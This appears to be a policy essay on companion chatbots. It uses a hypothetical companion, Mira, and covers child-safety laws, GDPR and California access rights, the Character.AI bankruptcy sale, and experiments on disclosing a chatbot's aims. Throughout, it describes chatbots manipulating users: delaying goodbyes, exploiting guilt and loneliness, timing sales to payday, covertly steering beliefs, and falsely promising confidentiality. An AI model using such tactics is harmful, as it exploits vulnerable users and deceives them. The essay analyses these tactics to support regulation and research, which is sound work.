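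Under this rule, if a child told a chatbot on Monday that they felt desperate, the chatbot could not draw on that conversation on Tuesday, even to be more careful. Adam's Law avoids this problem with its exception for safety.

Only New York's attorney general can enforce the ban, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The attorney general can also ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Such an order could cover both a system's written notes about a child and models trained on the child's data.

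### Mira's file if the user is a child

Suppose Mira's user is 15, has been lonely since their parents' divorce, and gets paid on Fridays for a part-time job. The operator knows the user's age. The table shows how the laws would probably apply from July 2027, when all of these rules will be in force.

| Line | New York | California | Washington | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Secret past | Banned if it presents Mira as human or as having feelings | Banned if Mira claims to be human or have feelings | Doubtful if it implies a human past | Probably allowed if clearly fiction |
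| (b) Unfinished topic at goodbye | Banned if it implies a friendship or uses personal information from an earlier session | Probably banned as discouraging breaks | Probably banned as designed to discourage breaks | Banned only if it arouses guilt or sympathy |
| (c) "Lonely", "responds to guilt" | May not be used in later sessions | Banned by default, and never usable for sales | No direct limit on the note | No direct limit on the note |
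| (d) Payday offer | Banned if the timing uses what the child said in an earlier session | Banned if it uses personal information to target the child | Banned only if presented as necessary for the relationship | Probably allowed |

Washington and Oregon restrict what Mira says to a child but mostly do not restrict her operator's notes. The operator could keep "responds to guilt" in the file and would break the law only when Mira used it in a prohibited way, such as by making the child feel guilty for leaving. California and New York also restrict the use of the notes, so they come closer to covering the payday offer. An offer timed to payday can look harmless in the chat because the objectionable part is the information used to time it.

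### Why ban a strategy instead of disclosing it?

Disclosure leaves a child with much of the work of resisting a chatbot's tactics. A 13-year-old who reads "Mira raises new topics because longer conversations make us money" still has to say goodnight to something that feels like a friend. A ban on such tactics makes the operator responsible for preventing them.

Bans on behaviour can also cover strategies that nobody wrote down. If Mira had learned in training to plead with users who say goodbye, her operator might have nothing to disclose, but in Oregon it would still have to take reasonable measures to stop her doing this to children. Regulators could test whether she still does it, without seeing the file, by posing as children and saying goodbye. A payday offer would be much harder to detect this way.

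It is difficult to list the right behaviours to restrict. Oregon's rule about goodbyes is probably too narrow, while New York's bans may be too wide. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that Gluck said the state's wording raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* makes a similar point about Washington's law, which does not define "excessive praise" and whose rule on return prompts might cover an ordinary reminder to continue a conversation. Restrictions on what chatbots say may also face free-speech challenges under the First Amendment.

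Extending Washington's whole list to adults would ban romantic role-play, which many of them want. Explaining to adults how the romance works would respect their choice better than banning it. But few adults choose a companion because it will make them feel guilty for leaving or tell them they must pay to keep the relationship. A state could ban those techniques for everyone and still allow romance.

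In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules on human-like interactive AI that included protections for adults. The draft would prohibit operators from making psychological control or dependence a design goal, and from obstructing users who want to leave an emotional companion. A rule against obstructing users who want to leave could apply to line (b) whatever the user's age.

American lawmakers have focused on children. Twelve states had passed some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026, according to LaCasse. In Congress, Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act, as introduced in 2025, would go further than the state bans on particular techniques by barring minors from using AI companions.

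Some adults may also benefit from the rules for children. Under Adam's Law, an operator that does not determine its users' ages must give everyone the protections for children. New York likewise requires operators to check that a user is an adult before offering features prohibited for children. An operator that skipped these checks would have to do without much of what is in Mira's file, for all its users, so an operator that profits from such files has a good reason to check ages.

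Requiring operators to disclose a strategy to adults would have some precedent. California, Washington and Oregon already make operators publish the details of how a companion chatbot responds to users who mention suicide. A similar document could explain how the chatbot responds when users say goodbye at the end of a chat.

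## Can users demand to see the profile and the plan?

In the EU, Mira's user can demand a copy of line (c), the note that they are lonely and respond to guilt, and probably of line (d), the offer planned for Friday. The goodbye instruction in line (b) applies to every user, so the right of access does not cover its text. Californians have a similar right to see what larger companies have inferred about them. A company that buys an operator can receive every user's data at once, without the individual requests that users have to make. When Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026, it put its users' chats up for sale along with risk scores it had given some of them.

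### What operators must tell users and hand over

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects personal data, which is any information relating to an identifiable person. It applies to every operator that offers its companion to people in the EU, even a developer working alone. Article 4(4) defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation, interests or behaviour. Software that reads someone's messages and records that they respond to guilt is profiling them.

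Operators must give users some information without being asked. Under Article 13, an operator that collects data from a user must explain what it will use the data for, on what legal basis, who will receive them and how long it will keep them. Article 14 sets similar duties for data that do not come from the user. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union about credit scores, confirms that Article 14 covers data a company generates itself. Mira's operator should therefore tell users that it draws conclusions about their character, though a general notice need not list each conclusion.

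Users have to ask to see the conclusions themselves. Article 15 gives them a right to a copy of their data and to details such as the purposes and recipients. The operator normally has a month to respond and cannot charge for the first copy. In a 2023 case about a dentist's patient, the Court of Justice held that people need not explain why they want their data. Dash and colleagues studied memory entries that ChatGPT users had obtained through such requests.

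### Seeing and correcting "responds to guilt"

The user can clearly demand a copy of line (c), because both halves of the note are about the user. It makes no difference that software wrote the note or that "responds to guilt" is a guess.

Correcting the note is harder. Article 16 lets people have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. If the note wrongly says the user has been divorced, the operator must correct it. But there is no record to check whether someone responds to guilt, and the operator could argue that the note accurately reports what its software concluded. The user could add a statement disagreeing with the note, but the guess would stay in the file.

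If the operator uses the note to sell things, Mira's user could invoke the stronger right in Article 21, which lets people stop a company from using their data for direct marketing, including any profiling for that purpose. The user wouldn't have to give a reason or prove that the note is wrong.

The right of access covers only what the operator holds when the request arrives. If the software discards a reward model's scores as soon as it has chosen a reply, the operator has none to hand over.

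### The immigration file and the exam script

Whether users can see a plan as well as a profile depends on what it means for information to "relate to" a person. The Court of Justice has considered this question for two kinds of document that resemble parts of Mira's file.

In *YS* (2014), people who had applied for Dutch residence permits wanted to read the "minutes" in their files, which are internal documents in which immigration officials give opinions on whether to grant the permits. The Court held that the facts about an applicant were personal data. Bloomberg Law's *The European Court of Justice's Key Decision Endorsing a Narrow Definition* lists these facts as name, date of birth, nationality, gender, ethnicity, religion and language. The Court held that the legal analysis in a minute was not itself personal data, although it could contain some. It regarded the analysis as information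 about how the authority had applied the law to the applicant's situation.

EU Law Analysis (2014) explains that the Court also reasoned that data protection law gives people access so they can check their data and correct mistakes, not to give them a general right to read official documents.

*Nowak* (2017) concerned Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, but the exam questions were not. Information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them, and opinions count as well as facts. The comments recorded what the examiner thought of Nowak's performance and could affect his career.

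Nowak's right of access did not entitle him to improve his marks. A candidate cannot use the right to correction to change wrong answers after the exam, but could use it if, for example, the examiners had mixed up two candidates' scripts.

| Material in the two cases | Is it the person's own data? | Closest part of Mira's file |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the applicant (*YS*) | Yes | The divorce and the payday |
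| Legal analysis (*YS*) | No | Arguably the decision to make an offer on Friday |
| Exam questions (*Nowak*) | No | The goodbye instruction |
| Examiner's comments (*Nowak*) | Yes | "Responds to guilt" |

### Is the Friday offer the user's own data?

The goodbye instruction in line (b) resembles an exam question, since the operator uses the same text for everyone and it contains nothing about this user. The same is true of Mira's fictional secret in line (a), so an access request would not spoil the story.

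Line (d) is harder to classify. The operator could compare it to the legal analysis in *YS*. On this view, the user may see and correct the payday, which is a fact, but the rest is only the operator's sales policy applied to that fact, much as the Dutch official applied immigration law to an applicant. "Offer the voice feature on Friday" is also neither true nor false, so it contains nothing to correct.

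The user has the better argument. Line (d) is meant to influence one person and may cost that person money, so its purpose and effect link it to them, as *Nowak* requires. Access also does more than help people correct their data. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained that it lets them check whether a company is using their data lawfully, and object or ask for erasure if not. Mira's user would need to know about line (d) to do either. The Dutch applicants also received a permit decision they could challenge, whereas Mira's user receives what sounds like a friendly remark.

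The UK's Data Protection Act 1984 excluded an organisation's intentions towards a person from the definition of personal data. The 1998 Act, which put the GDPR's predecessor into British law, expressly included them, but it let organisations withhold records of their intentions in negotiations with the person if disclosure was likely to harm the negotiations. Neither Act binds the EU's courts, but the 1998 Act shows that lawmakers implementing European rules thought a plan about someone could be that person's data.

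The answer may also depend on how the operator stores the plan. Suppose it replaces line (d) with one rule for all users, "Offer the voice feature on the evening after payday", and a separate entry recording that this user gets paid on Fridays. The user could then obtain the entry but probably not the rule. The software would combine the two only on Friday evening, and might keep no record of this. An operator that wanted to reveal as little as possible would have good reason to design its files this way.

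### Asking what the data are for

Users may learn more about a general rule by asking why the operator uses their data. Mira can bring up an unfinished topic at bedtime only if the software finds one in her user's earlier conversations. The instruction to do this is not personal data, but the conversations are, and Articles 13 and 15 require the operator to state why it uses them. An honest answer would be "to keep you talking when you try to leave". For the payday entry, it would be "to offer you paid features when you have money".

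The operator would probably prefer to describe its purpose as "to provide and personalise our service", and the GDPR does not specify how detailed a purpose has to be. In their guidelines on transparency, the EU's data protection authorities have criticised vague wording, such as saying that a company may use personal data "to develop new services". If they were equally strict with companion chatbots, data protection law would require much of the purpose disclosure that the AI Act leaves out. It would not cover strategies that use no personal data, but a companion that remembers its user has few such strategies.

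### Is a chatbot's choice of words an automated decision?

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, people can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision about them rests solely on automated processing and has legal or "similarly significant" effects. Article 22 allows companies to make such decisions only if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents.

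*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* shows how hard it can be to get that information. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to one Austrian court, the information she received even suggested that she was creditworthy.

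Another Austrian court had ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed CK a proper explanation. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough, so CK went back to court. The dispute was still unresolved when the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025.

The Court held that people in CK's position have a right to a clear and concise explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. One suitable method is to tell people how different data would have changed the result. For line (d), the explanation might be "If you hadn't mentioned when you get paid, Mira would not have offered you the voice feature that evening."

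Most of Mira's replies probably do not give her user this right. When software picks one of four possible replies, it arguably makes a decision, since the Court interpreted "decision" broadly in an earlier case on credit scores. But a reply that delays bedtime by a minute hardly affects the user as much as being refused a job or a loan would. The voice feature, at €10 a month, would cost as much as CK's phone contract, but CK could do nothing to get the contract, whereas Mira's user can turn the offer down.

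Some uses of a profile could have a significant enough effect. The EU data protection authorities' guidelines on automated decisions, which the Court cited in CK's case, say that targeted advertising usually doesn't, but may if it exploits a person's known vulnerabilities, for example by repeatedly showing ads for high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty. If Mira used the note about guilt to sell to a user in debt every payday, that user would have a reasonable case. A user automatically locked out of their account because of a risk score would have an even clearer case.

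### When the operator claims a trade secret

An operator may respond to an access request by claiming that the material is a trade secret. Under EU law, information is a trade secret only if it is not generally known or easily available in the relevant trade, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A well-tested method for timing offers could qualify. A profile entry such as "responds to guilt" is a weaker candidate, because its value comes mainly from being right about one user, whom rival companies may never deal with.

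Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests in each case and can order full or partial disclosure.

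Mira's operator therefore could not settle the matter just by claiming a trade secret. But in practice, the user would have to complain to an authority or sue before anyone independent examined the claim. Unlike users, authorities can demand all the personal data and other information they need for an investigation. An authority could read Mira's whole file, including the goodbye instruction, even if the user had no right to a copy of it.

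### A European proposal to restrict access requests

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that would make some access requests easier to refuse. A company could reject a request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. The Commission was concerned about, among others, people who make requests hoping to provoke a refusal and then demand compensation.

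A user who only wants to know what Mira's operator has written about them should be safe under this rule. Someone collecting evidence for a consumer claim might not be, because the operator could argue that the request has little to do with data protection. Under the Court's 2023 ruling on the dentist's patient, the operator cannot refuse a request because of that motive.

The proposal would also narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for a company that cannot reasonably identify the person it is about. This would change little for Mira's operator, because it knows whose account each note belongs to.

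### California's right to see inferences

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives people a right to know the specific pieces of personal information that a business has collected about them. The Act defines personal information to include inferences used to create a profile of someone's characteristics, "psychological trends" or "predispositions", among other things. A note in a chatbot's user profile that someone "responds to guilt" describes a predisposition.

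In Opinion No. 20-303 of March 2022, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, concluded that people have a right to see an inference a business generated internally if the business drew it from the kinds of personal information listed in the Act and used it to create a profile. He rejected the reading that a business has not "collected" a conclusion it reached itself. The right applies even if the business worked from public records or bought the underlying data. It does not cover an inference made only for a passing task, such as working out a full postal code to deliver a parcel.

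Bonta treated trade secrets much as the Court of Justice later did. A business may keep its algorithm secret but must disclose the conclusions the algorithm produces about a person. If it withholds a conclusion as a trade secret, it must be able to prove that the conclusion is one. Bonta's opinion does not bind courts, although they usually take such opinions seriously.

California's right of access has limits that the GDPR's does not. The Act covers only businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $26 million, buy, sell or share the data of at least 100,000 Californians or households, or earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. Many small companion apps fall outside it. The Act's right to deletion covers information collected from the consumer, so a user who finds "responds to guilt" in their profile may be unable to have it deleted. Since 2023 users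 have had the right to ask the business to correct such an entry, but, as in Europe, they would find it hard to prove a guess wrong.

The Act's general definition of personal information is broad enough that Mira's user could also ask for line (d), the scheduled offer. But Bonta was writing about inferences, and the offer is something the business intends to do, so a California court would have to decide whether the business had "collected" it too.

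California's newer rules on automated decisions will not help users much. From January 1, 2027, businesses must explain on request how they used automated technology to make significant decisions about someone, such as whether to give them a loan, a home, a job or health care. The rules expressly exclude advertising. An earlier draft would have covered extensive profiling for behavioural advertising, but California's privacy agency removed that part in 2025.

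### Italy's fine against Replika

The best-known European data protection case against a companion chatbot concerned more basic failures. Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika in February 2023 and fined its American operator, Luka, €5 million in April 2025.

According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, Luka had not identified a legal basis for its use of personal data, which breached Articles 5(1)(a) and 6 of the GDPR. Its privacy policy breached the transparency rules in Articles 12 and 13. The authority also found breaches of Articles 5(1)(c), 24 and 25(1), which require companies to limit the data they use and build data protection into their products. Luka was not checking users' ages when the authority blocked the app, although it claimed to exclude minors. It later introduced checks, but the authority found them deficient.

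The summary describes the privacy policy only as "inadequate in several respects". The authority's 2023 blocking order objected that the policy left out key information about how Replika used personal data, especially children's. Neither the summary nor the authority's press release of May 19, 2025 mentions hidden goals or psychological profiles. The fine is therefore a precedent for giving companion users a proper privacy notice, but not for showing them a file like Mira's.

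An appeal was pending when the authority announced the fine. The authority opened a separate investigation into the model behind Replika, asking Luka what kinds of data it had used, how it had assessed the risks and whether it had anonymized the data.

### What Character.AI put up for sale

Users rarely see everything an operator holds about them, but a company that buys the operator may see all of it. Character.AI's bankruptcy gave outsiders a rare view of what such a buyer receives.

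The company listed its assets for sale in a court filing in November 2026. According to *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026), the list included the app, the AI models, users' account information and chats, and advertising and analytics data. It also included records of users' consents, age checks and choices to opt out of advertising.

The planned sale also included at least one kind of inference about users. Each chat was linked to the user's profile and IP address, and to a "risk score" if Character.AI had flagged the user, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). The advertising and analytics data may have contained other inferences, such as guesses about people's interests. None of these accounts mentions psychological notes like line (c), or explains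 how Character.AI calculated the scores or whether users could see them.

A buyer could infer much more from the chats themselves. Some were with characters posing as therapists or doctors, and users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. A buyer with a language model could produce a file like Mira's from these chats even if Character.AI had never written one.

### What Character.AI had told its users

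Character.AI's privacy policy stated, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." But the US Trustee's office, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, found the policy "ambiguous" because it suggested that the company could sell at least some users' chat histories. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, reports that the office also quoted a chatbot that, when asked about privacy, called itself "a safe, confidential space" and promised to share nothing without the user's permission.

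Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that a character posing as a therapist had made a similar promise to testers from two consumer groups. Even if nobody at the company had approved these promises, users who asked their companion about privacy had little reason to check its answer against the privacy policy.

Forty attorneys general told the bankruptcy court they had concerns the day after Character.AI asked it to approve the sale process. The US Trustee's office asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser to the court on what data the company may sell and on what terms. Oregon's attorney general announced the ombudsman's appointment on November 18, Nguyen (2026) reports in *Keeping Kids Safe*.

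### The objection by 42 attorneys general

On November 14, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed the day before, as its lead bidder. They signed a contract for $10 million, a price other bidders would have to beat at auction. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) found that the contract required a court order allowing users' data to move without anyone's further consent. Character.AI made several promises in the contract about privacy and age checks, but they would expire when the sale closed. The buyer did not commit to any privacy or safety rules for afterward.

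In late November, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale, which covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. They argued that the proposed terms would let a new owner ignore the old privacy policy, refuse to delete users' data and resell it. They also said Character.AI had told bidders about safety failures and legal risks that it had not disclosed to the court, the states or users. They asked the court to reject the lead bidder and argued that any sale should exclude children's chats and other sensitive data.

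Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* that the judge approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder anyway, after Character.AI revealed that the New York investment firm Octave Advisors was behind it. This settled only who would open the bidding, and the court still had to decide whether to allow the sale.

### The result of the auction

Smirks and Pangs won the December auction. Its bid was worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's technology, which does not include users' chat histories.

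In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company says the deal is not a sale of user data to a data buyer. It says user information is moving with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and conversations. This is a fair point, because many users would be upset if a companion they had talked to for a year forgot them. But it justifies transferring the chats only so that users can continue them, not for every other use a new owner might make of them. It also does not explain why the buyer needs the risk scores, although some could help it protect people in danger. The announcement does not mention the scores, so it is unclear whether they are still part of the deal.

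Under the December terms, the buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18 or any associated data, which is one of the things the attorneys general wanted. How well this protects children depends on whether Character.AI knows which users are children, since the account of a 14-year-old who registered as an adult could still be transferred.

The exclusion also may not remove what the AI models learned from children's chats. Jones argues that a model can retain personal information from its training data even after a company deletes the original conversations. The Federal Trade Commission has dealt with this problem by ordering companies to destroy their models. In 2022, for example, it made the diet company WW delete algorithms built with data the company had collected from children under 13. The attorneys general cited such cases when they asked the court to exclude models trained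 on sensitive data from the sale.

Bankruptcy judge Brendan Shannon must still approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, 2026. Character.AI expects to complete the sale around December 31.

Californians who have told Character.AI not to sell their data cannot rely on that choice to stop the transfer, because the state's privacy act generally does not count handing over data in a bankruptcy as a sale. However, a buyer must notify users before using the data in a materially different way. Users' right to know is more useful here. On Bonta's reading of the act, a Californian whom Character.AI has flagged can ask the company for the risk score now, if it is part of a profile. After the sale closes, they could ask the new owner for it, if the act covers that company.

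## Would disclosure protect users, and what form could it take?

Telling people what a chatbot has been set up to do seems to weaken its influence on them more than telling them it is an AI, which does little. In two experiments from 2026, disclosing what the chatbot was set up to do cut its influence by half or more, though in a third it barely changed what people chose. People in all three experiments used the chatbot only once, and briefly. The effect on someone who has talked to a companion chatbot such as Mira every night since a divorce is unknown.

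### What an AI label changes

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), researchers showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change this effect, although almost 95% of the people who saw one believed it.

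In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested AI labels in live conversations because a chatbot, unlike a written message, can adapt to objections. They had 1,500 British adults discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot instructed to win them over with facts and not to reveal that aim. Some participants saw no label. Others had to spend at least ten seconds on a card explaining that they were about to talk to an AI, and a banner repeated this throughout the chat. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without the label and by 13.1 with it. The experiment was large enough to rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

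The label probably failed because people learned nothing new from it. At least 98% of participants in every group knew that they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. An AI label is even less likely to inform people who have installed a companion app.

### Could reminders do harm?

New York requires operators to repeat the AI notice during long conversations, and Washington will do so from January 2027. In a February 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argue that such reminders may be useless or even harmful to some users. Laestadius's university, UW-Milwaukee, summarised the paper in *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

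The two researchers point out that people in relationships with chatbots already know what they are talking to and become attached anyway. Many confide in a chatbot because software will not judge them or gossip, and confiding makes people feel closer. A reminder could therefore strengthen the attachment it is supposed to weaken. Someone who feels that only Mira understands them may also feel lonelier when reminded again that Mira is not a person. In the most extreme case, the researchers fear, a reminder could encourage suicidal thoughts in a user who wants to join the companion in its own world. One young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message, which shows that the wish can exist but is not evidence that a reminder caused it.

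None of this comes from an experiment that compared companion users who received reminders with those who did not. Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works, calls the paper a commentary and says its authors want researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them.

The closest experimental evidence comes from *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, 2025), which reports nine studies with more than 6,000 participants. Participants rated the same AI-written messages as more supportive when they thought a person had sent them. Even suspecting that AI had helped write a supposedly human message made it less comforting. Being aware of the AI can therefore reduce comfort, which fits both the warning about lonely users and the lawmakers' hope that awareness will weaken attachment.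 However, these participants were learning who had written a message, whereas Mira's user would be hearing yet another reminder of something they already knew.

The cases for and against reminders are therefore both plausible but largely untested. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo suggest finding out when to send reminders and when to pause them, rather than abolishing them, since one sent during a chat about films may do less harm than one sent during a conversation about loneliness.

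### What happens when people learn the chatbot's purpose

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also tested purpose disclosure. A third group saw the AI label and a box that began, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The box named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions, and revealed that it had been told to hide its aim. The chatbot behaved the same way as in the other groups because its software had no information about which disclosure people had seen.

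In this group, support for the policy rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. Participants reported looking harder for flaws in the chatbot's arguments. They did not leave early, and wrote slightly more messages on average than people who had seen no label (3.4 versus 3.0). The card revealed the aim, the method and the secrecy together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

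*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested disclosing manipulation while it was happening. In the study, 488 American participants asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money, and the chatbot covertly steered them towards a harmful belief. After its third reply, about half the participants received a warning and a short tutorial. From then on, they saw a small tag on each manipulative reply. Opening the reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic and explained which hidden aim it might serve. Participants moved 3.3 points out of 100 towards the harmful belief with these warnings, compared with 15.3 points without them.

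This is the largest protective effect in the three experiments, but an outside company couldn't easily reproduce it. Smith and colleagues' chatbot recorded its chosen tactic before writing each reply, so their software didn't have to detect manipulation. When two of the researchers tried to label 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier's labels matched theirs hardly more often than chance. An operator has an advantage over an outsider because it can look up its own instructions.

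The evidence from advertising is less encouraging. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 frequent readers of e-books, who each chose a book to receive afterwards. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. With an ordinary search page, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book, which is close to chance. When a chatbot was instructed to promote these books, 61.2% did. When the researchers also warned people about the promotion and labelled each promoted book "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one.

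The drop of 5.7 points was not statistically significant. Given the published margins of error, the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to about 12 points. Even a 12-point drop would leave the chatbot far more effective than the search page.

One possible reason for the difference is that the sponsored books were no worse than the others. People have a reason to resist if they learn that a chatbot is designed to change their politics or lead them into risky investments, but someone who likes the sound of a sponsored novel may not care why the chatbot mentioned it. If this is right, a label on Mira's Friday offer would put off people who didn't much want the voice feature, and the others would buy it anyway, knowing why they had been asked. The label would still make the offer more honest.

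No experiment seems to have told users what their companion was set up to achieve and then measured whether they stayed longer or spent more. The nearest result is De Freitas's finding, reported without figures, that curiosity is less likely to keep people in a conversation when they suspect manipulation. Attachment could weaken the effect of disclosure, because people forgive those they are fond of, or strengthen it, because the discovery would feel like a betrayal. Researchers could test this without much difficulty by repeating the goodbye experiment by De Freitas and colleagues with regular companion users and showing half of them a notice about the goodbyes first.

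### Five ways to tell users, or someone else, about Mira

An operator could disclose its plans before sign-up, publish its prompts, give users a page with their profile, have Mira answer truthfully when asked, or open its files to an inspector. The table shows how much each would reveal about lines (b) to (d) of Mira's file, and about a habit she learned only in training.

| Form | (b) Goodbye instruction | (c) "Lonely", "responds to guilt" | (d) Payday offer | Habit learned in training |
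|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement before sign-up | In general terms | Only that such notes exist | In general terms | Only if the operator has tested for it |
| Published system prompt | Word for word | No | Only if it is a rule for all users | No |
| Profile page | No | Yes | The payday, and the plan if the page includes it | No |
| Truthful answer when asked | If the model received it | If the model received it | If the model received it | Not reliably |
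| Inspection | To the inspector | To the inspector | To the inspector | Often, through testing |

### A statement before sign-up

A short statement of purpose is closest to what Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested. It reaches people before they become attached, when it is easy to stop using the chatbot. It can cover every line without revealing anyone's private details, and it takes almost no effort to write.

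Disclosing a chatbot's instructions damages the operator's reputation more than an AI label does. Participants who had read the instructions judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it, while those who saw only the AI label did not. An operator that volunteered such a statement could lose customers to a rival with the same practices and a vaguer notice, which is a good argument for requiring all operators to publish a statement in a standard form.

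The statement's timing is a weakness. Participants in the experiment read the card minutes before the persuasion began, but Mira's user might read the statement in January and hear about the sister in June. Repeating the whole text every evening would teach people to ignore it. Smith and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tried an early version of their warnings on 12 people. A panel that permanently listed every tactic overwhelmed the testers, who rarely used it. They did notice the small tags under individual messages and liked being able to open them for more detail. Mira's operator could similarly put "Timed for your payday" under the Friday offer, with an explanation for anyone who taps on it.

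A statement can also be sincere but wrong. The operator may believe that Mira "supports your wellbeing" and write this, while a reward model scores her replies by whether people write back. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a purpose disclosure depends on what the company reports, and argue that such disclosures should be binding and auditable. The operator could reduce the risk of error by describing Mira's behavior as well as its goals for her. For instance, it could say goodbye to her several hundred times from test accounts and report how often she tried to continue the conversation. That figure would be accurate even if nobody knew why she did it.

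### Published system prompts

A company that publishes the prompt itself isn't tempted to paraphrase it. Users are less likely to mistake an instruction like "When the user says goodbye, raise an unfinished topic" for kindness than a paraphrase like "Mira enjoys a good conversation".

Anthropic has published the main prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024. They give users a good idea of how the company asks Claude to behave, and within what limits, but they are incomplete. In May 2025 the software developer Simon Willison noted that the published prompt for Claude 4 omitted the instructions for tools such as web search, which had leaked separately. Anthropic also doesn't publish the prompts that other companies write for products built on Claude, so if Mira ran on Claude, her user would not find line (b) in Anthropic's published prompts.

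xAI began publishing prompts for Grok in May 2025. It did so after an unauthorised change had made the chatbot bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Yet people learned of Ani's orders to be jealous and expect adoration that August from a fault in xAI's website. A company can therefore publish the instructions for its main assistant while users of its companion remain in the dark.

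Even a complete prompt leaves out the notes, the timed offers and everything the model learned in training. Chai's early reward model made conversations much longer, but it would not have appeared in a prompt.

Operators object that rivals would copy their prompts. This would harm a small company whose product is mostly a well-written character on a rented model. It would do less harm to a company that has trained its own model on millions of conversations, since a copied prompt would not reproduce that training. Operators would also risk less by publishing only their rules on keeping users in the chat, using their data and selling to them. Mira's instructions to delay goodbyes, for example, would be very useful for users to know about but of little use to a rival.

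Publishing only those rules would also protect the story, because readers would see line (b) but not Mira's secret past. However, the operator could easily cheat by moving line (b) into the character description as "Mira has always hated goodbyes". Someone independent would have to check that the unpublished part contains only fiction.

### A page where users read and correct their profile

Unlike a general notice, a profile page can show each user the operator's opinion of them. If the operator has written its notes in words, it only has to display them. Displaying a trait that exists only as a pattern inside the model is harder, but Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built an early dashboard that does this, described in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*.

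They worked with a small open model from Meta, LLaMa2Chat-13B. First they had language models write thousands of conversations by imaginary users of known age, gender, education or social class. Then, for each trait, they trained a simple program called a probe to recognise it from the model's internal numbers:

estimated probability of the trait = σ(*θ* · *x*)

Here *x* is a list of 5,120 numbers that the model computes while processing the conversation, and *θ* is a list of weights, one for each number. The program multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and σ turns the total into a probability. A dashboard beside the chat displayed these estimates as the conversation went on.

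Users could also correct an estimate. If a user raised the estimate of their education, for example, the software shifted the model's internal numbers in the direction associated with more education, and the model wrote a new reply. Changing the profile could substantially change its answers. The chatbot had suggested direct flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's social class to low, it claimed that none existed.

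Chen and colleagues tested the dashboard with 19 people, most of them students or researchers. After six turns, its estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Across whole conversations, it was more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Several participants felt uncomfortable seeing how the chatbot profiled them. One still preferred having the dashboard, because the chatbot would build a profile of her either way and she wanted to be able to see and change it.

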